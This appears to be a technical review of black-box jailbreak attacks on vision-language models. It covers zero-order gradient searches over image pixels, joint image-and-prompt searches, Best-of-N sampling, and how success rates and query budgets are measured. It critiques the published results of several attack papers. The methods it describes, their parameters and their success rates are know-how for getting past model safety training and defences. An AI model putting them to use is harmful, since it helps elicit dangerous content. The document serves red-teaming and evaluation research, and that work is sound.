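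Searching within one patch raises the expected cosine between the estimate and that patch's gradient to 0.014, compared with 0.002 for a search over the whole image. But a patch contains only part of the image's gradient. If the gradient is spread evenly over the 49 patches, the part in each patch has a seventh of the full gradient's length, so the expected cosine between a patch estimate and the full gradient is 0.014 / 7, or 0.002. Two queries therefore give the same expected alignment with the full gradient whether the search covers one patch or the whole image, so the lower dimension of a patch does not by itself show that patches save queries.

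Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *QEBA*, an attack on image classifiers, that searching in a smaller space helps only if that space contains more than its proportional share of the gradient, which a randomly chosen space does not. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so they drew coarse random patterns and enlarged them smoothly to the size of the image, or used only low spatial frequencies. In their experiments, a space with a sixteenth of the dimensions could hold half the gradient's length. By their formula, that doubles the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients for 100 queries from about 0.02 to 0.04, although the paper gives the improved figure as around 0.06.

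In the Zer0-Jack experiments, updating an image patch by patch worked better than updating it all at once. Chen and colleagues tried patch sizes from 16 pixels to the full 224 and found 32 the best. They attribute the worse results of larger patches to noise in the gradient estimates, and those of smaller patches to a lack of global information. A sweep of the image takes 98 queries with 32-pixel patches but only two when the whole image is updated at once, so a comparison at an equal number of sweeps would favour smaller patches. In the paper's ablation, updating patch by patch also improved a white-box attack, which uses exact gradients and so has no estimation error. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than less noisy estimates, perhaps from recomputing the direction after each partial update.

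Coordinate-wise search also did fairly well. When Chen and colleagues adapted ZOO to jailbreaks, it succeeded on 86% of requests to MiniGPT-4, compared with 95% for Zer0-Jack.

### Is the estimate unbiased?

Chen and colleagues' estimator averages to the true gradient divided by d, the number of dimensions, because they draw u from the unit sphere, where its squared entries add up to 1 rather than d. They call it an unbiased estimator of the real gradient, citing Spall's earlier work, but the average of an unbiased estimator would equal the gradient itself. In the toy problem, the unit directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 give estimates of (1, 1) and (2, −2). Their average is (1.5, −0.5), half the true gradient. For a 32 × 32 patch, the average is the true gradient divided by 3,072.

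Shamir's version of the estimator includes the missing factor of d. Even then, its average is the gradient of a smoothed version of f, whose value at each point is the average of f over a small ball around that point. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* derives the same result for an estimator that uses one query per step. Smoothing does not change a linear function like 3a − b, and it changes any smooth function only slightly when h is small. Spall describes his estimator as almost unbiased, with a bias proportional to h².

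The missing factor has no practical effect on the attack. Zer0-Jack subtracts α times the estimate from the patch, so an estimate 3,072 times too small gives the same step if α is 3,072 times larger. Anyone who tunes α by trial and error corrects for the factor without noticing. It matters only to someone who reuses a step size from an attack with exact gradients.

The choice of h matters more. Chen and colleagues tested five values on MiniGPT-4, each a tenth of the one before, with success rates of 43%, 72%, 95%, 62% and 11%. The last rate is no better than with an unaltered photograph. A large h places the measurement of f too far from the current image to give its local slope, while a very small h makes the difference in f disappear in rounding error. The headline result uses the best value, which an attacker would have to search for on an unfamiliar model.

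### What the two attacks achieved

The table gives the main results. Both teams drew 100 test requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues call their version Harmful Behaviors and pair each request with a random photograph. MM-SafetyBench-T has 168 text-image pairs in 13 categories. The column for unaltered images gives the success rate with the test set's own pictures.

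| Attack | Model | Test set | Judge | Unaltered image | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SPSA | InstructBLIP | AdvBench, 100 | people | not reported | 83% |
| ZO-SPSA | LLaVA | AdvBench, 100 | people | not reported | 73% |
| ZO-SPSA | MiniGPT-4 | AdvBench, 100 | people | not reported | 60% |
| Zer0-Jack | MiniGPT-4 | AdvBench, 100 | GPT-4 | 11% | 95% |
| Zer0-Jack | LLaVA 1.5 | AdvBench, 100 | GPT-4 | 1% | 90% |
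| Zer0-Jack | INF-MLLM1 | AdvBench, 100 | GPT-4 | 1% | 88% |
| Zer0-Jack | MiniGPT-4 | MM-SafetyBench-T, 168 | GPT-4 | 39.9% | 98.2% |
| Zer0-Jack | LLaVA 1.5 | MM-SafetyBench-T, 168 | GPT-4 | 14.3% | 95.8% |
| Zer0-Jack | INF-MLLM1 | MM-SafetyBench-T, 168 | GPT-4 | 26.2% | 96.4% |

Guan and colleagues optimised a single image for each model on 66 AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others. The optimisation took 10.3 hours for InstructBLIP, 19.4 for LLaVA and 29.5 for MiniGPT-4 on one A100 processor. This test had no baseline, so the image's contribution to the 83% is unknown.

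A second test used 40 harmful instructions in four categories, with GPT-4o as the judge. With an ordinary image, InstructBLIP gave harmful answers to between 5% and 40% of the instructions, depending on the category. With an image optimised with no limit on distortion, the range was 80% to 93.8%. The effect on LLaVA varied more by category. An image optimised within a distortion limit of 16/255 raised success from 15.4% to 62.5% in the violence and crime category, but only from 44.0% to 44.4% in the category for threats to humanity. Each category has so few instructions that a handful of answers can shift these rates by many points.

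The abstract of the ZO-SPSA paper reports the 83% alongside a claim of imperceptible changes. These should not be paired, because the AdvBench test set no limit on image distortion. The abstract also gives an attack success rate of 64.18% for images optimised on one model and tried on another, InstructBLIP. That figure is the share of toxic continuations on a benchmark of text snippets, and InstructBLIP produced toxic continuations 34.2% of the time with a clean image.

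The transfer results raise a further doubt about what the search found, because optimising an image on the target model itself made almost no difference. On InstructBLIP, the best images optimised on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA gave toxicity rates of 64.2%, 64.0% and 63.1%. On LLaVA, images from all three sources gave rates between 61.4% and 61.6%. The images may exploit a weakness that the models share, or any heavy distortion may make these models more likely to produce toxic text. Comparing the images with random noise of the same strength would help to decide between these explanations, but Guan and colleagues report no such test.

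Chen and colleagues used images of random noise as a control. On AdvBench, these succeeded on 10% of requests with MiniGPT-4 and on none with the other two models, which is good evidence that Zer0-Jack's search found something specific. Its 98.2% success rate on MM-SafetyBench-T is less impressive than it sounds, because MiniGPT-4 already failed on 67 of the pairs, or about 40%. Eleven of those failures were in political lobbying, more than in any other category, and whether an answer there counts as unsafe depends heavily on the judge. The AdvBench results are more informative because the baselines were only 11% and 1%.

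On AdvBench, ZO-SPSA reached 60% against MiniGPT-4 and Zer0-Jack reached 95%. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, because Zer0-Jack reached 93% on the 13-billion-parameter version, the size that Guan and colleagues attacked with ZO-SPSA. However, the figures do not show which search is better, because Zer0-Jack optimises a new image for each request, ZO-SPSA uses one image for all requests, and the two studies used different judges.

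Both papers present low memory use as an advantage, because estimating a gradient avoids storing the data a backward pass needs. For MiniGPT-4, ZO-SPSA used 16 gigabytes and took 55 hours, while the white-box attack used 32 gigabytes and took 9 hours. (The paper's text gives 5 hours for ZO-SPSA, but its table and its conclusion about longer running times contradict this.) Chen and colleagues report that Zer0-Jack needed 55 iterations on average, close to the 40 to 50 needed by the attack with exact gradients. That is about 5,400 queries per request if an iteration is a full sweep, or 110 if it is a single patch update.

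On GPT-4o, a specially written text prompt succeeded on 30% of requests by itself, 18% with an ordinary picture, and 69% with Zer0-Jack's optimised image. Since the ordinary picture made the prompt less effective, the optimisation accounts for 51 percentage points, not only the 39 by which the attack beat text alone. The paper's introduction calls this experiment a showcase, and it depended on both the special prompt and token scores. It shows that the search can work on a large commercial model, but does not measure how often it would succeed for someone who sees only replies.

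Images optimised on MiniGPT-4 and then simply shown to an OpenAI model were much less effective. They succeeded on 87 of the 168 MM-SafetyBench-T pairs, compared with 68 for the original images. The main text identifies the model as GPT-4o, but the appendix gives the same counts for GPT-4o mini. Of the 19 additional successes, 13 were in political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial or health advice. Neither the original nor the optimised images succeeded in the illegal activity and malware categories.

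### Noisy scores and single bits

All these searches compute f directly from token probabilities. When the attacker has to judge sampled replies instead, each measurement of f is noisy, and the two-point formula amplifies the noise. If each measurement has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. Dividing by 2h gives an error of σ/(√2 · h) in the slope, so halving h doubles the error.

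With u = (1, 1) and h = 0.01 in the toy problem, the two readings should differ by 0.04. If each reading has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14, and its sign is wrong about 39% of the time, which sends the step uphill. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference takes 50 pairs of readings, or 100 queries, for one direction. With h = 1, a single pair would nearly always give the right sign, but only because 3a − b is linear. On a real model, a probe that large would no longer measure the local slope. The problem is worse in high dimensions, because a random direction picks up only a tiny part of the gradient, which makes the true difference small.

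Scores from text are also coarse. A model will usually answer "red" to both of two slightly different photographs, so their scores are identical and the pair of queries provides no information. Image files can also be too coarse. The probes in ZO-SPSA change a typical colour value by far less than one brightness level. An open model accepts such fractions, but an ordinary image file rounds each colour value to a whole level, which would make both probes the same picture.

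One-bit feedback gives the sign of the difference but not its size, though under the right conditions little is lost. In QEBA, the attacker starts with an image exactly on the boundary between two labels, adds a small random change, and records +1 if the label is the wanted one and −1 if it is not. The attacker then estimates the gradient by multiplying each direction by its sign and averaging the results. Li and colleagues prove that with B directions at right angles to one another, in an image with m values, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about c√(B/m), where c lies between 2/π and 1. Knowing the exact slope along every direction tested would give about √(B/m), so for a fixed classifier each bit carries most of the useful information about its direction.

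This works only at the boundary, so after every step QEBA has to return to it by binary search, which takes more queries.

Even this becomes unreliable when the model samples its replies. A tiny step across a deterministic classifier's boundary always changes the label, but with a multimodal model the same step might only raise the probability of an unsafe reply from 0.49 to 0.51, so a single reply on either side is close to a coin toss. Detecting this difference at twice the standard error takes about 5,000 replies on each side, or 10,000 queries for one random direction. A search would need thousands of directions.

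## Changing the image and the prompt together

The searches described so far change only the pixels. An attacker can also change the prompt, and some image changes help only when the prompt changes too. Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer "blue" about the red bicycle from the earlier example. They add a small card reading "1. red, 2. blue" to the photograph. The card makes almost no difference if the prompt still asks what colour the bicycle is, and asking for item 2 makes no sense without the card. With both the card and the new question, the model will usually answer "blue".

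### Why changing one thing at a time can fail

Suppose the four possible pairs have these probabilities of producing the wanted answer:

| | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| New image | 0.08 | 0.60 |

A search that changes either the image or the prompt at each step, and keeps only changes that raise the score, starts at 0.10. Changing only the image lowers the score to 0.08 and changing only the prompt lowers it to 0.07, so the search rejects both changes and never tests the new image and prompt together, which score 0.60. Searching for the best image and the best prompt separately and then combining them also misses this pair, because the original scores higher in each search.

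Statisticians call the missing quantity an interaction. It is the effect of the new image with the new prompt, minus its effect with the original prompt:

(0.60 − 0.07) − (0.08 − 0.10) = 0.60 − 0.08 − 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.55.

If the two changes simply added up, the joint score would be 0.05.

Some interactions don't hinder a search that changes the image and the prompt one at a time. Suppose a new image doubles the chance of passing an input filter and a new prompt doubles the chance that the model complies. Either change raises a starting score of 0.10 to 0.20, and both together raise it to 0.40. The formula gives an interaction of 0.10, but a one-at-a-time search would still find both changes because each helps alone. In the table, the new image lowers the score with one prompt and raises it with the other, and no change of scale can remove that reversal. A one-at-a-time search gets stuck only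 when there is a reversal like this or when single changes have no visible effect, as with a run of identical refusals.

Testing every pair is the sure way to find the best one, but with 20 images and 20 prompts it takes 400 queries. One alternating pass takes 40, because it tests the 20 images with the current prompt, keeps the best image, and then tests the 20 prompts with only that image.

The rarer the working pairs, the more sophisticated the search has to be. If only one of the 400 pairs works, 40 pairs picked at random will include it 10% of the time. If 20 of them work, 40 random pairs will include at least one about 88% of the time, which makes random guessing a serious alternative to a more sophisticated search.

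Measuring an interaction takes more queries than finding a good pair by chance, because the errors in all four scores add to the error in the estimate. With ten replies per pair, the estimate of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.22. At similar rates, an interaction of 0.10 would need roughly 190 replies per pair to reach twice its standard error.

### How published searches choose the next pair

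PBI-Attack alternates between changing the prompt and changing the image. Cheng and colleagues hold the image fixed, try adding short strings from a prepared list to the prompt, and keep the string that draws the most toxic replies. They then hold the prompt fixed and choose among random changes to the image in the same way. As published, the algorithm adds the best new candidate even if the resulting pair scores worse than the current one. In the toy table, it would accept the new prompt at 0.07 and reach 0.60 at the next image step. This rule can move the search past some pairs that no single change would improve, but it can also discard a good pair.

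The published settings imply tens of thousands of queries. The list has 400 strings, and in their tests Cheng and colleagues found that 50 image changes per step worked best and that gains levelled off after nine rounds. With ten replies for each of these 450 candidates, a round would take 4,500 queries and nine rounds 40,500. The paper reports about two minutes per attack and several seconds per reply, which doesn't fit this count. Either the two minutes exclude most of the search as preparation, or the search tests far fewer candidates than the algorithm suggests.

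PBI-Attack succeeded on an average of 92.5% of requests across three open models and 67.3% across three closed ones. Without an attack, the averages were 23.8% and 15.7%, with individual models between 13.4% and 28.4%. The first stage uses gradients from a surrogate model, and each open model served as its own surrogate, so only the closed-model result applies to a black-box attacker. With an image prepared on a different open model, success on the open models was between 72.9% and 83.2%. With a random starting image, it was between 69.5% and 74.4%, still far above the rates without an attack. Cheng and colleagues credit the improvement over successive rounds to the interaction of image and text, but each round also adds queries and further changes, which could themselves explain the improvement.

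In another family of attacks, a model reads the target's replies and proposes the next image and prompt. *IDEATOR*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, gives an attacking multimodal model the goal, the previous image and the target's reply. That model writes a new prompt and a description of a new picture, which an image generator then draws. The search space is anything the two models can write or draw. For each request, the method starts seven lines of attack and allows three rounds in each, for at most 21 attempts.

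IDEATOR succeeded on 94 of 100 requests to MiniGPT-4, compared with 35 without an attack. The abstract reports the 94% with an average of 5.34 queries, but according to the paper's ablation, that average covers only successful attacks. If each of the six failures used all 21 attempts, the mean over all requests would be about 6.3. The 5.34 average also applies only if the attacker stops at the first success. The published algorithm has no such stopping rule, and people judged the replies, so an automated attacker would need a judge that reliably recognises success.

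Using the replies to refine an attack seems to have helped less than trying many different ideas. A single attempt succeeded on 45% of requests, only ten points above the baseline. Three separate first attempts reached 64%, and one line of attack refined over three rounds reached 68%. Seven separate first attempts reached 85%, while three lines of attack with three rounds each, nine attempts in total, reached 80%.

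Liao, Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *VERA-V*, instead train a small language model to produce good pairs. For each request, the model samples pairs of texts. One text of each pair appears as written words in a composite image, and the other becomes a generated picture beside them. The accompanying prompt never changes, so this is a joint search over two parts of the image and not over image and prompt. A judge scores every reply between 0 and 1, and training maximises the average of

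log J + log P − log q,

where J is the judge's score, P is a prior that favours plausible text, and q is the probability with which the model currently produces the pair. The last term rewards variety, since it is largest for pairs the model rarely produces. To improve this average, the attacker needs gradients of q, which come from the attacker's own small model. The target supplies only replies. The method samples eight pairs per step for at most five steps, or 40 queries.

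Feedback appears to matter a great deal here. On 50 requests to GPT-4o-mini, VERA-V succeeded on 66%, while drawing at least as many samples from the same attack model without training succeeded on 8%. But the untrained model must be a poor starting point, because CS-DJ, a fixed attack that also uses a composite image but does no search, averaged 30.8% on the same target over the full set of 200 requests. Part of the gap between 8% and 66% therefore reflects recovery from that poor start. On GPT-4o, VERA-V averaged 67.8% across two judges and CS-DJ 14.0%. Liao and colleagues compare VERA-V with other attacks but give no rate for the plain requests.

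Reinforcement learning can also choose among ready-made operations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a library of text and image operations and search over combinations of them. A judge's verdict and score on each reply help determine a reward. One network picks the next combination, while two others learn to predict each combination's reward. Their paper, *PolyJailbreak*, reports success rates above 95% on GPT-4o and Gemini. Its broad definition of success includes replies that explicitly refuse but still disclose useful details.

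Bayesian optimisation can be used when a few numbers describe the change. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome at untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The next query tries a setting where the predicted outcome is good or the uncertainty is large. Pi, Yang and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection*, use it to set the size, position and colour of a phrase drawn on a picture, and return to it whenever their search over additions to the prompt stalls. The phrase's settings take only six numbers (two coordinates, a size and three colour values), far fewer than a search over pixels has to handle. Like Zer0-Jack, though, the search needs the target's token scores.

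### Learning on some requests and attacking others

All of these methods can run a new search for each request. *STEERPROBE* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses its search queries on one set of requests, then sends a single query for each new one. It targets open models with activation steering, a defence that shifts a model's internal activations towards safe behaviour while it runs. Each request has 18 versions of the text and six of the image, including the originals. These form 108 pairs, 85 of which change both the text and the image.

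The attack tests 500 of the 10,800 pairs available for 100 calibration requests, picking those that seem likely to succeed or whose results would be most informative. It uses the results to fit a logistic model that predicts success from the wording and the operations used. It then freezes the logistic model and sends only the highest-scoring pair for each new request. On the 168 test requests from MM-SafetyBench, the attack averages about four queries per request, including calibration, compared with 108 if it tested every pair.

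Most of the candidates change both the image and the prompt, but the predictor has no interaction terms. It adds one contribution for the text and another for the image operation, so it ranks the image operations in the same order whatever the text. It therefore cannot learn that one wording works best with a sharpened image and another with a compressed one. It could still find the best pair in the toy table if it had data on all four, because the 0.60 for changing both raises the averages for the new image (0.34, against 0.085 for the original) and the new prompt (0.335, against 0.09 for the original).

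Across 18 combinations of model, defence and benchmark, the method raised the average rate of harmful responses from 7.43% to 18.36%. It started from published attacks, so 7.43% is not the rate for plain requests. On undefended models, it raised the average from 22.74% to 26.11%, although it lowered the rate in two of six cases.

Random choice accounts for much of the gain in attack success. On Qwen2-VL-7B with the NullSteer defence, the original inputs succeeded 5.36% of the time, a random candidate 19.64%, the single pair of operations that did best in calibration 22.02%, and the learned choice 27.62%. With another defence, L2S, the rates were 3.57%, 16.07%, 2.38% and 19.64% in the same order, so using one fixed pair for every request was worse than choosing at random. These defences seem to depend on the exact form of the input, so almost any rewording weakens them. Learning which rewording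 to use adds a smaller gain.

### Does the image do any work?

An image-prompt pair can succeed because of its prompt alone. To test for this, an experimenter needs a two-by-two design like the toy table, with the original and new prompts each tested with a control image and with the attack image. The choice of control determines which effect is measured. Comparing no image with a blank one measures the effect of sending any image, which can be large, as the blank-image study found. Comparing a blank image with an unrelated photograph shows whether ordinary visual content matters. Only comparing the unrelated photograph with the attack image measures the effect of what the search or design added. For an image with optimised pixels, random noise is a further control, as in the Zer0-Jack tests.

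Removing the image is a misleading control when the image carries the request. If the prompt asks for item 2 on a card and there is no card, the model cannot give the wanted answer even if it would not refuse. The whole effect then seems to come from the image, even though the image only supplied missing information. A fairer control puts the card's words into the prompt. If that version succeeds equally often, the effect came from the information rather than its visual form. This applies to the attacks in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, which move parts of a request into pictures. After tests on six leading models, the paper concludes that safety training on text does not automatically transfer to images.

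In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) ran controls on 313 requests. In the PolyJailbreak study, Wang and colleagues paired 400 harmful instructions with different images, including a white canvas and an image of the instruction's text. The table shows the success rates from both studies alongside those from the GPT-4o test of Zer0-Jack in the previous section.

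| Model and attack image | Text only | Control image | Attack image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CS-DJ composite | 1.3% | 0.0% (unrelated) | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o, Zer0-Jack's optimised pixels | 30% | 18% (ordinary) | 69% |
| LLaVA, instruction in writing | 37.0% | 64.5% (white) | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.2-Vision, instruction in writing | 24.3% | 15.0% (white) | 3.5% |

In both GPT-4o tests, the control image lowered the success rate and the attack image raised it, which is good evidence that something specific to the attack image mattered. The CS-DJ comparison is weaker evidence, however, because the text probably changed along with the image. CS-DJ normally puts the request in the image and replaces the bare request with harmless-looking text, and the 28.4% success rate matches the rate from its ordinary run. No test paired the harmless-looking text with an unrelated image.

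With LLaVA, a white canvas alone accounts for 27.5 of the 39.5 points that the written instruction added. (The paper elsewhere gives 45% for what appears to be the same text-only condition, which is still well below 64.5%.) With Llama 3.2-Vision, every image condition scored below text alone.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that images amplify jailbreaks in both models, and report that the success rate on Llama rose from 21.13% with text only to 32.5% with images, averaged over two styles of prompt. The 32.5% comes from a column that combines all the text and image conditions. The values in that column are higher than the rate for any individual condition, so it must count a request as a success if any of the inputs worked. Several attempts will usually succeed more often than one, even if the images have no effect, and the combined rate cannot fall below the text-only rate because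 it includes the text-only attempts. Taken separately, the conditions suggest that images make jailbreaks less successful on Llama.

IDEATOR's ablation is close to a two-by-two factorial design. The success rates were 35% with no attack, 85% with the image part alone, 86% with the text part alone, and 94% with both. The interaction is 94 − 85 − 86 + 35 = −42 points, so the two parts seem to substitute for each other more than they reinforce each other. The ceiling at 100% explains some of this, since simple addition would predict 136%. The 35% also probably comes from one attempt per request, while the attacks had up to 21. With equally many attempts the baseline would be higher, and the interaction would be positive if the baseline passed 77%. The ablation therefore doesn't settle whether the interaction is positive or negative, but it shows that on MiniGPT-4, adding the second part to either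 one raises the success rate by only eight or nine points.

### Does the picture have to match the request?

If the image and prompt work together, swapping images between requests should lower the success rate, even though the test still includes every image and every request. Chen and colleagues tested this with composites of 12 tiles, in which three tiles carried parts of the request and the other nine showed scenes generated to match it. They then reassigned the scenes among the requests, which left file size, visual detail and the number of tiles essentially unchanged. The success rate fell by 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B (95% interval 6 to 17), but they found no significant effect on the four other models in the main comparison. This is the cleanest evidence of an interaction among these studies, though the effect is modest. The drop could instead have occurred because scenes showing some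 other harmful activity made the model more cautious.

Two earlier tests disagree about the value of relevant pictures. *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity* (2025) replaced the illustrations in an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded 82.8% of the time with relevant pictures, 75.5% with coloured boxes and 69.9% with random noise. Relevant pictures thus added 13 points over noise, with gains of four to 24 points across the five categories, but the attack usually succeeded without them.

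*Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) placed the same written clues on relevant, blank or unrelated backgrounds. Against GPT-4.1-nano, attacks with unrelated backgrounds succeeded most often in three of four categories. In one category, the success rate was 67.7% with unrelated backgrounds, 35.5% with relevant ones and 38.7% with blank ones. Judging by these rates, each category had only about 30 requests, so some of the differences may be chance, but they don't support the idea that a picture must match the request. In both experiments, the attacks kept much of their success when the scenery changed but the written material remained.

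VERA-V's ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B also suggests that the attack's success depends mostly on written words. The full composite, with a written part, a generated picture and unrelated distractor images, succeeded on 80% of 50 requests. Success fell to 70%, a difference of five requests, when more writing replaced the generated picture, and to 34% when a second generated picture replaced the writing.

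Image details that an experiment isn't meant to test can have effects as large as these. Chen and colleagues found that CS-DJ succeeded on 60% of requests to Gemma-3-4B with the attack's usual white padding, but on 41% with unrelated pictures and much less white space. That 19-point gap is larger than the effect of matching the scenes to the request on Qwen3-VL-8B. Varying the number of different distractor pictures from one to nine, with the layout fixed, made almost no difference on Gemma. A control image with slightly different borders could therefore create an apparent image effect or hide a real one.

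## Success rates and the number of queries spent

A success rate means little without the number of tries behind it, which is why IDEATOR's 94% is hard to compare with its 35% baseline. To make such figures comparable, an evaluator can fix the query budget B (the most target queries allowed for one request) and report ASR@B, the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds within B queries. If request i first succeeds at query Tᵢ, with Tᵢ infinite when it never succeeds, then

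ASR@B = (number of requests with Tᵢ ≤ B) / n,

where n is the number of test requests. Plotting ASR@B for every B up to the largest budget tested gives the success-budget curve, which can rise or stay level but never falls.

### Averaging the number of calls

It is harder to say how many queries an attack usually needs, because some requests never succeed. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, report average target calls (ATC), where a target call is another name for a query. Each success contributes the number of queries up to and including the first success, and each failure contributes the whole budget:

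ATC = (1/n) Σᵢ min(Tᵢ, B).

ATC depends heavily on the query budget. An attack that succeeds at the first query on half the requests and never on the rest has an ATC of 5.5 with a budget of 10, 50.5 with a budget of 100 and 500.5 with a budget of 1,000. In one of He and colleagues' tests, an attack had an ATC of 100.0 because it failed on every request and the budget was 100. Leaving out the failures is no better, since the attack in the example would then average one query despite failing on half the requests. IDEATOR's figure of 5.34 queries is an average that leaves out failures.

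The curve already contains the ATC. Query b + 1 goes out only if the first b have failed, so

ATC = (1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B−1)),

with ASR@0 = 0. This is the area above the curve. The median is less sensitive to the cap, because it is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%, and extending the test beyond that point doesn't move it. If the curve never gets there, the evaluator knows only that the median exceeds B.

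### Many tries at a small chance

Suppose that every try at a request succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. An attack with an ASR@1 of 1% would therefore succeed on most requests for someone who can try each one 90 times.

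This assumes that p is the same for every request. Suppose half the requests have p = 0 and the other half have p = 0.02. The ASR@1 is still 1%, but the ASR@90 is ½ × (1 − 0.98⁹⁰), or about 42%. As K increases, ASR@K approaches 50%, rather than the 100% it would approach if every request had p = 0.01. The single-try average therefore does not determine the curve. For a given average, any spread in p lowers ASR@K for K above 1, because raising p adds less to a request's chance of success within K tries when p is already high.

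With a budget of 90, the ATC is similar in the two cases, at 59.5 in the uniform case and 65.9 in the mixed case. Without a cap, the average would be 100 in the uniform case and infinite in the mixed case. After 90 failed tries, a request in the mixed case has p = 0 with a probability of 86%, so another 90 tries would succeed on only about 12% of the remaining requests, compared with 60% in the uniform case.

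Adaptive searches break the independence assumption. PAIR, PBI-Attack and IDEATOR all use earlier replies to choose the next input, so the chance of success changes from one try to the next. If pⱼ is the chance of success at try j when all earlier tries have failed, the overall chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K).

In an adaptive search, the chance of success on later tries may grow as the search learns, or drop to zero if it gets stuck. A single-try test measures only p₁, the chance of success on the first try. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes adaptive jailbreaks from its forecasting method for this reason. To see how the curve varies, an evaluator can shuffle the stored outcomes if the tries are independent, but has to rerun the whole attack if the search is adaptive.

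The success rate also depends on whether the attacker repeats one input or tries new ones. Suppose that one in ten variations of an image has a 10% chance of success per query and the rest have none. Sending 90 different variations once each succeeds about 60% of the time. Sending one randomly chosen variation 90 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because there is a 90% chance that the chosen variation never works. Both procedures use 90 queries and have an ASR@1 of 1%.

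### Eleven text attacks on a shared budget

He et al. ran 11 published text attacks under a common protocol. Three use fixed, hand-written templates. One is Best-of-N sampling, which sends random variations of a request until one succeeds. In the other seven, a language model writes or revises the prompts. They tested the attacks on five models, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, two standard collections. Each attack could make up to 100 calls per request, except the template attacks, which ran out of templates after at most eight. Refused, blocked and warm-up calls all counted towards the limit.

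TAP, one of the seven, grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts. Against Llama-3.1-8B on the HarmBench requests, TAP succeeded on 60.5% within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. TAP still had the lower ATC, 16.2 against 27.4, because most of its successes came early.

The lead at 100 calls is only nine requests out of 200, but the order was the same on JailbreakBench, at 95% and 90%. Whether TAP is overtaken depends on the target. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, TAP was still ahead after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. The table shows the average ASR (%) over all five targets on JailbreakBench for five of the attacks.

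| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite the request before each call, had the highest success rate at every query budget, while PAIR's rank varied. Among the eight non-template attacks, PAIR was last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100.

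To check that a few unusual requests had not produced these patterns, He and colleagues resampled the HarmBench requests 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their shapes, although the intervals for some attacks overlapped at particular budgets. These intervals reflect only the choice of requests, and rerunning a randomised attack or changing the judge would add uncertainty. The early part of a curve may also understate how well attacks that begin with preparation could do with few queries. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, begins with four warm-up rounds, and someone with only five calls would presumably set it up differently.

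A separate test on newer models used a stricter judge and a limit of 20 calls. Across GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Best-of-N had an average success rate of 7.0% and TAP had 35.0%. Because the test stopped at 20 calls, it is unknown whether Best-of-N would eventually overtake TAP on these models.

All these results are for text, and the percentages and rankings may not hold for images. Queries can be counted the same way for images, and a ranking at one query budget may again fail at another. The differences could well be larger for images. Zer0-Jack needs 98 queries for a single pass over the picture, so its ASR@5 would be close to that of an unaltered image, while an image prepared on a surrogate model may succeed on the first query.

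### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on text, images and speech. The method requires no token scores, gradients or memory of earlier replies. For text, it varied each request by randomly changing its characters. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time.

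In the image experiments, the request appeared as writing inside a picture. Each try changed the size of the picture, the font, colour and position of the writing, and the coloured blocks behind it, while the accompanying text prompt stayed the same. With up to 7,200 tries per request, the success rates were:

| Model | ASR@7,200, images |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
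| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% |

Text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks on every model that Hughes and colleagues tested with both. On GPT-4o, text attacks reached a success rate of 87% after 7,200 tries. This is weak evidence that image inputs are safer, because the two attacks varied their prompts in different ways. The text attack altered the characters themselves, while the image attack altered the appearance of the writing but never its spelling.

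The variations clearly mattered. Sending one plain picture of the request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 times never produced a harmful reply. The paper compares this with 56% for the varied pictures, which must be an error, since it reports only 33% for that model after 7,200 tries. The attack also worked at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, so nearly all the variety has to come from the input.

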